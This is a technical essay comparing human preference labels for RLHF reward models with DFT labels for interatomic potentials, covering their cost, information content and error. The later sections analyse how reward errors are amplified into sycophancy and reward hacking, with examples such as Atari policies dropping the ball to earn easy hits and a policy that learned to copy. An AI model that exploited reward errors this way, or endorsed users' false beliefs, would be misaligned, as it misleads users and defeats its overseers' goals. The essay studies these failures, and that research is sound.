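| Preference pair for Skywork-Reward-V2 | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | 10 to 70 cents |
| DFT on about 50 beryllium atoms, highest precision level | 17 minutes on one A100 | 55 cents |
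| Average DFT calculation for OMol25 | 60 core-hours | $1.80 |
| Code comparison with written reasons | 10 minutes | €2.50 |
| DFT on a large training structure | 270 core-hours | $8 |
| Specialist's comparison (illustration) | 15 minutes | $25 |

Human labels therefore cost more than density functional theory labels for some pairs of tasks and less for others. The range of cases a model must cover can affect the total cost more than the choice of reference. At $1 each, the 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would cost $1.4 million. Six billion core-hours for OMol25 would cost $180 million at the assumed rate, although a company using its own idle machines would pay less. A potential for potassium alone costs a few dollars because it describes only one element.

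### 391 numbers from one calculation

A DFT calculation returns much more information than a human preference label, which records a choice. For a periodic cell of 128 atoms, it gives one energy, 384 force components (three per atom) and six stress components, which describe how the energy changes as the cell stretches or shears. Once the program has found the electron density, the forces and stresses take little extra computation.

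These 391 numbers may contain very little new information. In a perfect crystal of a metal such as copper, the pulls on each atom cancel, so all 384 force components are zero. A potential that respects the crystal's symmetry predicts those zeros before any training. The calculation adds only an energy and, because the crystal is cubic, one independent stress. In a liquid, the atoms have different surroundings, so the forces add much more information, though some surroundings will still be similar.

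Meng and colleagues' results show that the number of force components a calculation gives is only loosely related to its usefulness. A calculation on an eight-atom cell gives 24 force components, and one on a 54-atom cell gives 162. Yet potentials trained on cells of at most eight atoms predicted most properties of solid potassium about as well as those trained on 54-atom cells. The small-cell potentials were less accurate on forces, which they tended to underestimate. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because small repeating cells contain too many crystal-like structures, in which the forces are low.

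A few labels can also replace many direct calculations. *"One defect, one potential" strategy for accurate machine learning prediction* (2025) describes potentials that predict how the atoms around a crystal defect vibrate. The direct method displaces every atom in each of three directions, so a 300-atom cell requires about 900 DFT calculations. Training the potential required 40. But for small cells and a less demanding functional, fitting the potential took longer than doing all the DFT calculations.

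### At most one bit from a choice

In information theory, one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes are equally likely. A choice between two outputs can carry no more than that. If the labeller matches the intended judgement with probability p, and each output was equally likely to be the better one, the choice carries

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about the intended judgement. At p = 0.85, this is 0.39 bits. At p = 0.70 it is only 0.12, so the less accurate labeller would have to charge less than a third as much to provide information at the same price.

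Suppose three people judge the same pair, each with 85% accuracy, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is right 94% of the time and carries 0.67 bits of information. If they judged three different pairs instead, their answers would together carry 1.17 bits. Repeating a comparison makes its label more reliable, but using the same number of judgments on different pairs gives more information.

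A label also adds less information when the reward model can already predict the answer. If the model gives one output a 95% chance of being better, and that probability is well calibrated, a label that is correct 85% of the time adds only 0.08 bits on average.

These calculations cover only which output is better. Training also uses the size of the difference in reward, which takes far more comparisons to measure. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the standard error of the estimated reward gap after n independent comparisons of the same pair is approximately

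SE = 1 / √(n P(1 − P))

where P is the probability that the first output wins. Near a gap of zero, P is one half and the formula becomes 2/√n. A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 400 comparisons, and leaves an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in P. If one output leads by three points, P is 95% and the same precision takes about 2,200 comparisons, because nearly everyone makes the same choice.

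At one minute and $1 per comparison, 400 comparisons take nearly seven hours and cost $400. Two DFT calculations at the fifth precision level give the energy difference between two arrangements of beryllium in about three minutes, for 10 cents. Human labels are far more expensive by this measure, but developers rarely need to know the gap between two responses so precisely. They usually spread the comparisons over many prompts, and the reward model learns from what the answers have in common, so 400 different pairs can teach it about accuracy, length and tone at once.

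### Why bits and forces don't convert

Force labels can also be measured in bits, but the result is misleading. In Baghishov and colleagues' data, force components have a standard deviation of 0.44 eV/Å, and calculations at the fifth precision level are typically within about 0.01 eV/Å of the most precise ones. If the forces and the errors are both treated as normally distributed, each component provides about 5.4 bits. A 128-atom cell with the same spread would then provide about 2,100 bits, more than 5,000 times as much as a choice that is correct 85% of the time.

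That ratio assumes that the forces are independent of one another and that the potential contains no information about them beforehand. Neither assumption holds in practice. DFT errors are also correlated. Baghishov and colleagues explain that small changes in the atoms' positions tend to leave the numerical error almost unchanged, so labelling many similar arrangements doesn't average it away.

Even if we could count the bits in each label exactly, the two fields would have no common scale, because a bit about the force on an atom doesn't help anyone rank two essays, and the two models may need very different numbers of bits. A more useful measure is the number of labels needed to reach a model that is good enough for its task. The silver iodide potential needed 39 DFT calculations to describe how silver moves through one material. Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 human labels for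 summarisation, and their policy still learned to copy. The tasks differ too much for these totals to show how much a single label contributes.

Large numbers of preference labels can add very little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an initial set barely improved the reward model. Performance improved steadily when the team curated the added pairs, using human verification for a small part of the data and automatic methods for the rest.

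### More machines or more people

Running DFT calculations in parallel saves time without using more compute. A hundred equal jobs on a hundred cores take about as long as one job on one core, and use the same number of core-hours as running them one after another.

Demand for DFT is uneven because each round of active learning selects a different number of arrangements. Many computing clusters allocate a fixed number of cores, so there may be idle cores in one round and too few in the next. Adding computers also speeds up a single large calculation only up to a point, because its parts have to exchange results. These are scheduling and hardware problems, and adding machines doesn't require training anyone to judge an arrangement of atoms.

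People can also label in parallel. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes crowd workers who labelled opinions in short texts. Each study finished within two days and cost about £828 including platform fees. That was 41 pence per example with three workers' labels, which implies about 2,000 examples. Student labellers took several weeks. Experts spent several hours refining existing labels, but having them label everything from scratch would have been expensive and hard to scale because few were available.

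Before a new labeller produces useful data, the developer has to find that person, explain the task and check the work. In the code-preference study, candidates compared eight pairs in a 15-minute qualification test, paid at €28 an hour. Each test therefore cost €7 whether or not the candidate passed, as much as half an hour of work on the main task at €14 an hour.

Competition from other developers also limits how many labels a developer can get. According to Lambert, labelling companies are often short of people and give priority to large budgets and influential customers. A six-week contract worth about $500,000 counts as small. Some companies delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Developers may also waste millions of dollars on data they never use in a final model, so each useful label costs more than the price per delivered label.

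Human labelling can still reach a large scale, as it did for Llama 2. The Skywork team worked more slowly, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months. The shortage of labellers is more serious for specialised work such as checking mathematical proofs, because a developer can't replace a mathematician by hiring more people who don't understand the proof.

### Ratings, rankings and explanations

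A simple choice between two answers records little of what a labeller noticed while reading them. If the comparison takes a minute, asking the labeller for more than a choice could make better use of that time.

One option is to have people rate how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Each rating on an eight-point scale could carry up to three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), but the extra detail can help only if the training method uses it. Lambert notes that early work with such a scale, including Anthropic's, still reduced the ratings to a two-way choice when training the reward model.

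People can also judge more than two outputs at once. Choosing the best of four gives at most two bits, while choosing between two gives at most one, but it takes twice as much reading, so the maximum information per minute of reading is the same. Ranking all four gives up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. If reading takes most of the time, a ranking gives at most 2.3 times as much information per minute as a single pair. The real gain is probably smaller, because ordering the outputs carefully also takes time.

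An explanation can give much more information than a choice alone. Suppose a labeller prefers a long answer to a short one because it includes a necessary warning. The choice would fit a preference for length equally well. A sentence of explanation rules that out. Without it, we would need more comparisons in which length and content vary separately.

Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* explained their reasoning aloud after making their judgements, which added 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item. These explanations were the most useful data for simulating an individual's judgements. Automatic records of how people used the interface took no extra time but helped least. A judgement and its explanation took about six minutes, in which an evaluator could have made roughly six judgements without explanations. An explanation is therefore worth the time only if it helps at least as much as five additional judgements.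 *PERSONAJUDGE* measured how well a model could imitate each evaluator, so it doesn't show whether explanations help that much when training a reward model.

The code-preference study suggests a similar increase in time. Its qualification test allowed less than two minutes per pair, while the task with written reasons took about ten minutes. The tasks were not identical, so writing the reasons may account for only part of the difference.

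A plain preference is like being told which of two atomic arrangements has the lower energy. A detailed critique is closer to a force, because it also shows what to change and in which direction. DFT provides the forces on every atom with little extra computation, but a person may take five times as long to explain a choice as to make it.

A labeller can also rewrite the answer, which shows the model a specific improvement. But the labeller then has to write a good answer, which Lambert considers far harder than recognising one, so corrections may take longer and fewer people may be able to make them.

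## How wrong the labels are

Averaging repeated labels reduces their scatter but not their systematic error, which shifts every answer in the same direction. If a single answer has a typical scatter σ and a systematic error b, the average of n independent answers has a typical error of

√(b² + σ²/n)

With scatter σ = 3 and systematic error b = 1, one answer is typically off by 3.2, the average of nine by 1.4, and the average of 900 by just over 1. Nearly all of DFT's error is systematic because it has almost no scatter, while human judgement has plenty of both scatter and systematic error.

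### Numerical errors in DFT training sets

Running a DFT program twice on the same atoms with the same settings gives nearly identical forces, but both results can be wrong. The program improves its estimate of the electron density step by step and stops when the energy changes by less than a set threshold. It also calculates some quantities on a grid of points. A loose threshold or a coarse grid produces nearly the same error in every run.

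By Newton's third law, the forces that the atoms of an isolated molecule exert on one another must add up to zero, so a nonzero total reveals a numerical error. Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, applied this test to several widely used sets of molecular training data. They then recalculated the forces for 1,000 randomly chosen structures from each of four sets, with the same functional but stricter settings.

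| Dataset | Structures with a total force below 1 meV/Å per atom | Typical error in a force component (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| ANI-1x (larger-basis part) | 0.1% | 33.2 |
| Transition1x | 60.8% | 26.9 |
| AIMNet2 | 42.8% | 4.8 |
| SPICE | 98.6% | 1.7 |

The total force is only a rough guide, because errors on different atoms can cancel. Transition1x passes the test more often than AIMNet2, but its typical error is larger because a few structures are badly wrong. Without them, its typical error falls to 4.0 meV/Å. In ANI-1x, most of the structures are affected, even though this part of the dataset uses a more detailed description of the orbitals and should have been more accurate. Kuryla and colleagues traced the nonzero total forces in the first three datasets to a time-saving approximation in older versions of the DFT program ORCA.

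Datasets of solids can have the same problem. In one part of OMat24, a large materials dataset, 65% of the structures exceeded the 1 meV/Å limit and thousands exceeded 100 meV/Å, because the convergence threshold was too loose.

The best general-purpose potentials now have force errors of about 10 meV/Å, so label errors of 30 meV/Å limit what a potential can learn. The test set usually comes from the same calculations, so a potential that had learned the correct forces would appear to be wrong. Fitting to many structures may average out errors that vary irregularly between structures, but stricter settings in the calculations remove them, for more computation per label.

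### Mixed datasets and different functionals

Stricter settings bring a calculation closer to the exact answer for the chosen functional. They do nothing about the error of the functional itself.

Total energies from two functionals can differ by whole electronvolts per atom, but *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) explains that these shifts come from an arbitrary zero of energy and cancel in any physical quantity. They cause errors only when someone trains a single potential on both sets of energies as if they were the same. Mixing of this kind probably caused MACE-MPA-0's errors for oxygen and fluorine on metals.

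Formation energies avoid the problem. A compound's formation energy is its energy relative to the pure elements, so the arbitrary zero cancels if the same functional supplies both. *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the formation energies of 380,190 identical structures under PBE and r²SCAN. The average difference was 107 meV per atom and the largest was 1,960. PBE was off by an average of 164 meV per atom against experiments on 1,234 compounds, and r²SCAN by 87.

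The difference averaged 181 meV per atom in ionic compounds, 73 in metallic ones and 62 in covalent ones, so subtracting a constant would not align the two datasets. But a neural network given only the structure could predict the difference with an average error of 14.3 meV per atom, so most of the difference is systematic rather than random. The test structures were a random sample of the same dataset, so the network may be less accurate on unfamiliar materials.

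Errors of this size can change which materials are predicted to be stable. PBE puts the energy of Fe₂O₃, the main component of many iron ores, 16.7 meV per atom above that of a mixture of competing phases, which would make it unstable. With r²SCAN it is stable. PBE also predicts the wrong main product for the reaction of barium oxide with titanium dioxide, while r²SCAN predicts BaTiO₃, which matches experiment.

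The network's correction fixed both cases, but it matched r²SCAN on only six of the eight compounds for which the two functionals gave different stability results. It also predicted that MoCl₄ is stable, although its r²SCAN energy is 116 meV per atom above the stable phases. Huang and colleagues advise checking close cases with explicit calculations.

### Checking DFT against better methods

Coupled-cluster theory describes the interactions among electrons more completely than DFT does. Chemists treat one version, CCSD(T), as the gold standard for many molecules. Its computation grows as the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the computation by 128, compared with about eight for ordinary DFT.

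*Finding the best density functionals for water* (Cui, 2025) tested more than 50 functionals on clusters of water molecules. For clusters of four molecules, the typical force error, averaged over all the functionals, was 140 meV/Å relative to CCSD(T). For clusters of 16, it was 144 meV/Å relative to a more approximate form of CCSD(T). Both errors are more than four times the numerical error in ANI-1x.

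Much of this error concerns the stiff bonds inside each molecule. The total force on a whole molecule matters more for how water molecules arrange themselves, and its average error was only 21 meV/Å in the smallest clusters. Cui also found that a simple correction to the oxygen–hydrogen bonds made BLYP, a functional with very large force errors, about as accurate as the best functional of a more demanding class. The average over 50 functionals includes some that few researchers would choose for water, so it is a better guide to the range of available references than to good practice.

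Chemical reactions are harder for DFT because bonds break and leave electrons unpaired. In *Reactive Chemistry at Unrestricted Coupled Cluster Level*, Allen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a potential on more than a million structures with DFT labels, then retrained it on 3,119 structures with coupled-cluster labels. Retraining improved the accuracy of forces by more than 100 meV/Å and of reaction energy barriers by more than 0.1 eV. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 eV in a barrier changes the predicted reaction rate about fiftyfold.

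Training on a few thousand labels from a better reference thus corrected an error that remained after training on a million DFT labels. Part of the gap may come from these particular DFT calculations, which kept all electrons paired, as is common in such datasets. The coupled-cluster labels aren't exact either. Allen and colleagues had to estimate the effect of a more detailed orbital description, which introduced an error of 73 meV/Å in each force component. They also removed structures for which coupled cluster was unreliable.

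Researchers can also use delta-learning, which trains a model on the difference between DFT and coupled cluster and adds its prediction to a DFT-trained potential. *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy* (2025) reports that the correction needed for liquid water was much smaller when the starting functional was r²SCAN. When the starting functional was PBE with a correction for weak long-range attraction, the final density was still about 2% too low.

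### Checking DFT against experiment

Testing a potential only against DFT can't reveal DFT's own errors. *UniFFBench* (2025) criticises the common practice of both training and testing potentials on DFT, and offers a benchmark based on experimental measurements. *Energy & Force Regression on DFT Trajectories is Not Enough* (2025) describes a chain of standards in which researchers test potentials against DFT, new functionals against CCSD(T), and CCSD(T) against experiment.

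More DFT labels don't correct errors in the functional that produced them. For diamond, *Machine-Learned Force Fields for Lattice Dynamics at Coupled-Cluster Level Accuracy* (2025) notes that common functionals underestimate the frequencies of some vibrations. Every new label from such a functional describes the same slightly soft bonds, and a potential that fits the labels better reproduces the error more closely. A better functional can make up for some fitting error. Preferred Networks, the developer of *Matlantis-PFP v8*, reports that its potential, trained on r²SCAN, agrees better with experiments and high-accuracy references than DFT calculations with PBE do.

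All members of an ordinary committee share the error of the functional they were trained on, so their disagreement doesn't measure it. To estimate that error, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, trained five potentials, each on a different variant of DFT, and combined them with adjustable weights. They fitted a range of plausible sets of weights, rather than one best set, to measured properties of 222 molecules and 44 solids. The spread of predictions over that range estimates the error relative to experiment.

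They then simulated liquids, which had not been used in the fitting. Across 20 liquids, the average error in density was 0.48 g/cm³ for the worst of the five potentials and 0.30 for both the best potential and the weighted combination. The spread tended to be large where the prediction was far from the measured value. In the gallium simulations, the error appeared to arise because the liquid contains two kinds of local structure and DFT gets their proportions wrong.

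The five variants are closely related, so they may share an error that their spread doesn't show. Experiments also contain errors. In some cases where the predicted uncertainty was too small, including molten salt and liquid scandium, Kellner and colleagues suspect the measurements were at fault.

### How often people agree

Early RLHF papers reported how often two people chose the same output. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., OpenAI, 2020) reported that labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries, and that researchers agreed with one another on 73%. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported 73% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between researchers and crowd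 workers.

Two people who choose at random agree half the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and both people find it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73% then corresponds to p of about 84%, and agreement of 63% to about 75%. The figures come from different tasks and outputs, so they don't show that one company's labellers were better than another's. The calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that people's mistakes are independent, and these assumptions often fail.

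### Carelessness, ambiguity and values

Low agreement has several possible causes, which call for different remedies. Labellers may be careless and click without reading. The question may be ambiguous, so that careful labellers judge different things. For example, if the prompt asks for an explanation of a diagnosis without saying who will read it, one labeller may judge the answers as a patient would and another as a doctor would. Or labellers may understand the question in the same way but want different things, such as a blunt answer or a gentle one.

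Further questions can help separate these causes. If someone gives a different answer a week later, they were probably careless or indifferent. If disagreement shrinks once the instructions name the reader, the question was ambiguous. If each person keeps giving the same answer to a clear question but people still disagree with one another, they probably have different values or tastes. Developers who collect one label per pair can't run any of these tests on their data.

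In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Michael Zhang and co-workers sorted the disagreements in existing preference datasets and attributed most of them to factors such as unclear tasks and differing tastes in style. This suggests that carelessness is often not the main cause of disagreement.

Careless answers are still common enough to matter. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) collected preferences about videos of a self-driving car from 259 people, and only 146 passed the quality checks. The checks included comparing normal driving with a car that ran a red light. Participants had to strongly prefer the good driving and report extreme confidence, so the checks probably excluded some attentive people too.

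### Mistakes and different goals in Atari games

Video games have a score, so researchers can compare human labels with a known answer. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained policies on nine games, using both recordings of an expert player and comparisons of clips. Their contractors mislabelled 5–10% of comparisons.

To test how much such mistakes matter, the team generated labels from the true score and deliberately made some wrong. Mistake rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must explore for a long time between rewards. The harm may be greater because most pairs of clips from such a game contain no reward, so only a few labels are informative.

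The reward model allowed for some random mistakes by labellers. It replaced its predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, which amounts to assuming that one answer in ten is a coin toss. Suppose the model is 99.9% sure that clip A will win and the labeller picks B. The adjustment reduces the penalty in the training objective from 6.9 to 3.0, so a single mistake changes the model less.

This adjustment does not correct systematic differences, and Ibarz and colleagues found several. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors penalised the character's deaths, which the score does not, and the resulting policy was passive. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the policy sometimes benefited from dropping the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. The contractors seem to have been trying to help by rewarding steps towards the goal. In one game, Beamrider,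 human labels worked better than those generated from the score, probably for the same reason.

Each game had very few runs with human labels, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the passive policy and the dropped balls show its direction clearly. The team could identify these problems because it had the score. A preference between two essays has no such score, so the same kind of error could go unnoticed.

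### Three labellers with the same bias

Asking several people and taking the majority is the usual remedy for mistakes. The 94% accuracy of three independent labellers, each right 85% of the time, is the chance that all three or exactly two of them are right:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

Now suppose that the shorter answer is better in 100 out of 1,000 pairs, but all three labellers always choose the longer one because they prefer longer answers. On the other 900 pairs, they are right 85% of the time, as before.

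| Labellers per pair | Mistakes on the 900 ordinary pairs | Mistakes on the 100 length-biased pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 100 | 235 |
| 3 | 55 | 100 | 155 |
| 11 | 2 | 100 | 102 |

Voting removes almost all of the independent mistakes but none of the shared ones. When the shared bias is weaker, voting can add mistakes. If each labeller wrongly picked the longer answer in 85% of these 100 pairs, a single label would be wrong 85 times and a majority of three would be wrong 94 times.

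The shared bias also makes the labels look better. It lowers each labeller's accuracy from 85% to 76.5% but raises the agreement between two labellers from 74.5% to 77%, because they always agree on the 100 pairs that the bias makes them get wrong. A developer who selected labellers for high agreement could end up selecting for the bias.

Asking three people with the same bias is like repeating a DFT calculation with the same functional. Changing the functional can reveal an error that repetition can't. For human labels, using labellers with different biases can do the same, as can a check that the bias doesn't affect. If the bias is about length, for example, a developer could have people compare answers that differ in content but have the same number of words. Such a check works only for biases that someone has thought to look for.

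### Labellers' beliefs about the agent

A preference can depend on what the labeller thinks of the agent in training, whereas a DFT force depends on the positions of the atoms and not on how good the potential is. Suppose a car can take a short road beside a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road earns 10 points if the car gets through and loses 100 if it falls, while the long road always earns 0. The short road is worth 8.9 points on average if the chance of falling is 1%, but −12 if it is 20%. Two careful labellers with the same values will therefore give opposite labels if one trusts the car and the other doesn't.

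Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real choices. Before labelling, one group watched a video of the simulated car driving well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and left less room for error. People who had seen the crash chose the safer clips more often than those who had seen good driving.

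The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, with 46 people in each group. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels could be larger or smaller. The study shows that beliefs can shift preferences, but not that they often do when people compare text.

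Simulated labels gave some idea of how a labeller's wrong expectations affect the agent. In a small grid world with a cliff, the researchers varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated labeller expected it to. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 points when the labeller expected no random moves, but 1.71 when the labeller expected them 30% of the time. When half of the agent's moves were random, it earned −7.36 if the labeller expected that and −8.45 if the labeller expected none. Correct expectations gave the best score at three of the four noise levels. At the other, 10%, the agent scored higher when the labeller expected no random moves.

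A preference for the safe road may be the more useful label for an agent that will remain clumsy. Dandekar and colleagues therefore suggest showing labellers a representative sample of the current policy's behaviour before they choose. The policy changes during training, so the right label for the same two clips could change too. A DFT label doesn't change when the potential does, so researchers can reuse it with any later version.

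### Disagreement as information

A majority vote treats the minority's labels as mistakes. If the minority wanted something different, the vote discards a real preference. Many researchers therefore argue that a reward model should represent disagreement instead of removing it.

Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer a short answer and 40% firmly prefer a detailed one. A reward model with one score per answer can match this split by scoring the short answer log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. The gap would be the same if everyone slightly preferred the short answer and chose it six times in ten, so training treats the two situations alike. With a drift penalty of weight β = 0.1 and a starting model that produces both answers equally often, the ideal policy gives the short answer about 98% of the time. In the first situation, 40% of people would almost always get the answer they didn't want.

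A developer who records which labeller made each choice can do better. They could train a reward model that learns a separate score for each group, and a policy that asks users which kind of answer they want. When a prompt is ambiguous, asking may be better than giving either answer. These methods need repeated labels from the same people, and they can also preserve mistakes. If 15% of the choices are careless clicks and the reward model treats them as a minority view, it will learn preferences that nobody holds.

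If disagreement is information, the reference for a preference is a range of answers that depends on who judges, the instructions and what the labeller expects of the agent. Potentials are similar in that a DFT energy is usable only together with the functional and settings used to compute it.

Combining the different answers is harder for preferences. Kellner and colleagues could use experiments to decide how much weight to give each functional, but a developer has no experiment that could settle how to weigh people who want short answers against people who want long ones. The developer has to choose the weights, for example by training on the majority's answer.

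## Which errors fresh labels remove and which they reinforce

The score that a reward model gives an output has three parts:

r(x,y) = v(x,y) + b(x,y) + e(x,y)

Here v is the true value of output y for prompt x, b is the reference error and e is the fitting error. If people judge a worthless answer (v = 0) to be worth 1.5 points and the reward model scores it at 2, then b is 1.5 and e is 0.5. A new label gives information about v + b, so labelling the current policy's outputs reduces e on the kinds of outputs the policy now produces but does not change b.

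### The policy that training aims for

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

average of r − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the outputs of the policy π. It is zero if the policy still equals the starting model π₀. To find the best policy, define

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

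where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and substituting the result turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π\*. Written out in its three parts, the best policy is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(v/β) · exp(b/β) · exp(e/β)

An error in the reference that adds one point to a response's reward thus shifts the ideal policy toward that response exactly as much as one point of true value would. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that practical algorithms such as PPO only approximate this ideal policy.

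Suppose the reward model predicts people's judgements perfectly, so e = 0. A correct, plain answer has v = 1 and b = 0, while a wrong but persuasive one has v = 0 and b = 1.5. The starting model gives the plain answer 90% of the time and the persuasive one 10%.

| Policy | Share of wrong answers | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| β = 1 | 15% | 1.08 | 0.85 |
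| β = 0.5 | 23% | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.1 | 94% | 1.47 | 0.06 |

The reward rises with each row of the table while the true value falls. People only mildly prefer the wrong answer, choosing it 62% of the time by the Bradley–Terry formula, but training makes the model almost certain to give it. New labels would show the same 62%, so they would give the reward model nothing to correct. A β of 0.1 is within the usual range, which Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) put at 0.01 to 0.1 in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, though the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

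If the starting model also gives a padded answer 1% of the time, with v = 0.5, b = 0 and e = 2, then at β = 0.1 the policy pads more than 99.9% of its answers. Labels on those answers reduce e to zero and the padding disappears. The policy then gives the wrong persuasive answer 94% of the time, because of the reference error that the fitting error had been hiding.

Repeated rounds can make this worse if each one measures drift from the previous round's policy instead of the original model. Kim and colleagues show that the effect then compounds, so that K rounds at β give the same result as one round at β/K. In the two-answer example, five rounds at β = 0.5 raise the wrong answer's share from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and then 94%. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) prevent the compounding in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* by keeping the original model as the anchor in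 every round.

### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues apply the same formula to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that training changes the frequency of endorsement by

Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. When the penalty is strong, the sign depends only on whether endorsing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When it is weak, a few endorsing answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome even if the average points the other way.

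One study tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge to a correct answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers increased sycophancy, and the increase was larger when there were more answers to pick from. On the other prompts, it reduced sycophancy.

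The theory assumes unlimited labels, so any bias left in the reward comes from the people who gave the labels. But the reward models in the experiments were trained on limited data, so their preference for agreement could be partly fitting error. The 30–40% figure therefore estimates the sum of human bias, b, and fitting error, e, and more labels would reduce only e.

Shapira and colleagues also note that there is little to amplify if the starting model rarely produces answers that endorse the false belief. That protection weakens as β falls. If the wrong answer in the example started at 0.1%, its share would rise to 0.3% at β = 0.5 but to 13% at β = 0.1.

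Loosening the penalty doesn't always do harm. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the reward as the true value plus an error term. They prove that if the error is independent of the true value and large errors are exponentially rare, a looser penalty can raise the true value without limit, provided that the value has no upper limit. If large errors are more common than that, some policies get enormous rewards by occasionally producing a hugely overrated output, even though they stay close to the starting model and are no better than it.

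The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly seemed to be of the safer type. A search for high-scoring text found a gain of only 1.9 points, in strings that a language model would almost never write. But Kwa and colleagues concede that error and value are probably not independent in practice. They are not independent in the worked example, where the lower-value answer has the error.

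### False minima in potentials and in DFT

Molecular dynamics follows the same formula, with the negative of the energy replacing the reward and kT replacing β. The energy a learned potential predicts is also the true energy plus b and e.

Suppose the second of two arrangements is really 0.03 eV higher in energy than the first, but the functional puts it 0.02 eV lower, an error of 0.05 eV. At 300 K, a simulation then spends 68% of its time in the second arrangement when it should spend 24%. Cooling increases this error, as reducing β does, and at 100 K the simulation spends 91% of its time there instead of 3%.

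Structure searches are more vulnerable to a potential's errors than simulations are. To find a material's stable crystal forms, a search generates thousands of random arrangements of atoms, relaxes each one to a nearby energy minimum, and keeps the minima with the lowest predicted energies. It starts from arrangements that a simulation at ordinary temperatures would never reach, and keeping the lowest predictions favours structures whose energies the potential underestimates. If 10,000 candidates had the same true energy and the potential's errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 meV per atom, the lowest predicted energy would be almost 40 meV per atom too low on average. Picking the best of many answers with a reward model favours overrated answers for the same reason. *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials* calls the relaxation of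 random structures a stringent test of a potential.

*Ephemeral data derived potentials for random structure search* (2022) describes a loop that limits the number of false minima. Researchers search with the current potential, run DFT on distorted copies of the minima, refit the potential and search again. *Global structure searches under varying temperatures and pressures* (2025) reports that even a silicon potential with high predictive power occasionally produced false minima. The study ran DFT on every minimum from each search and retrained the potential on the results. *Globally-stable and metastable crystal structure enumeration using polynomial machine learning potentials* (2024), a similar study of nine elements, also left the final comparison of stability to DFT.

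A DFT calculation exposes a structure that only the potential favours, such as the false minimum in silver gallium selenide, but not one that DFT itself wrongly favours. PBE wrongly makes Fe₂O₃ unstable against competing phases, so a search that uses PBE for both its labels and its final check will reject the compound at both stages. Fresh labels can reinforce this error by reducing the random fitting errors that might have led the potential to rank Fe₂O₃ correctly by luck.

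### Why a low test error is no guarantee

Reward models can also fail when people's judgements contain no systematic error. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises a 2025 mathematical analysis of whether a low average error on the training distribution guarantees a good policy. The analysis measures regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, as a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst. A data distribution counts as safe if every reward model with an error below a chosen limit leads to a policy with regret below another chosen limit.

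Any data distribution that gives every output some probability is safe if the error limit is strict enough. But the rarer the rarest output is, the stricter the limit must be to guarantee safety, and language models have vast numbers of rare outputs. For any fixed error limit, the data are unsafe if they seldom include the outputs of some bad policy.

Suppose nearly all answers to a prompt have a true value of 1, and one bad answer, with a value of 0, turns up once in a million. The reward model scores the bad answer at 10 and all the others correctly. Its average error is 0.00001, and a set of 60,000 comparisons would probably not contain the bad answer. Yet at β = 0.5 the ideal policy gives that answer 98.5% of the time.

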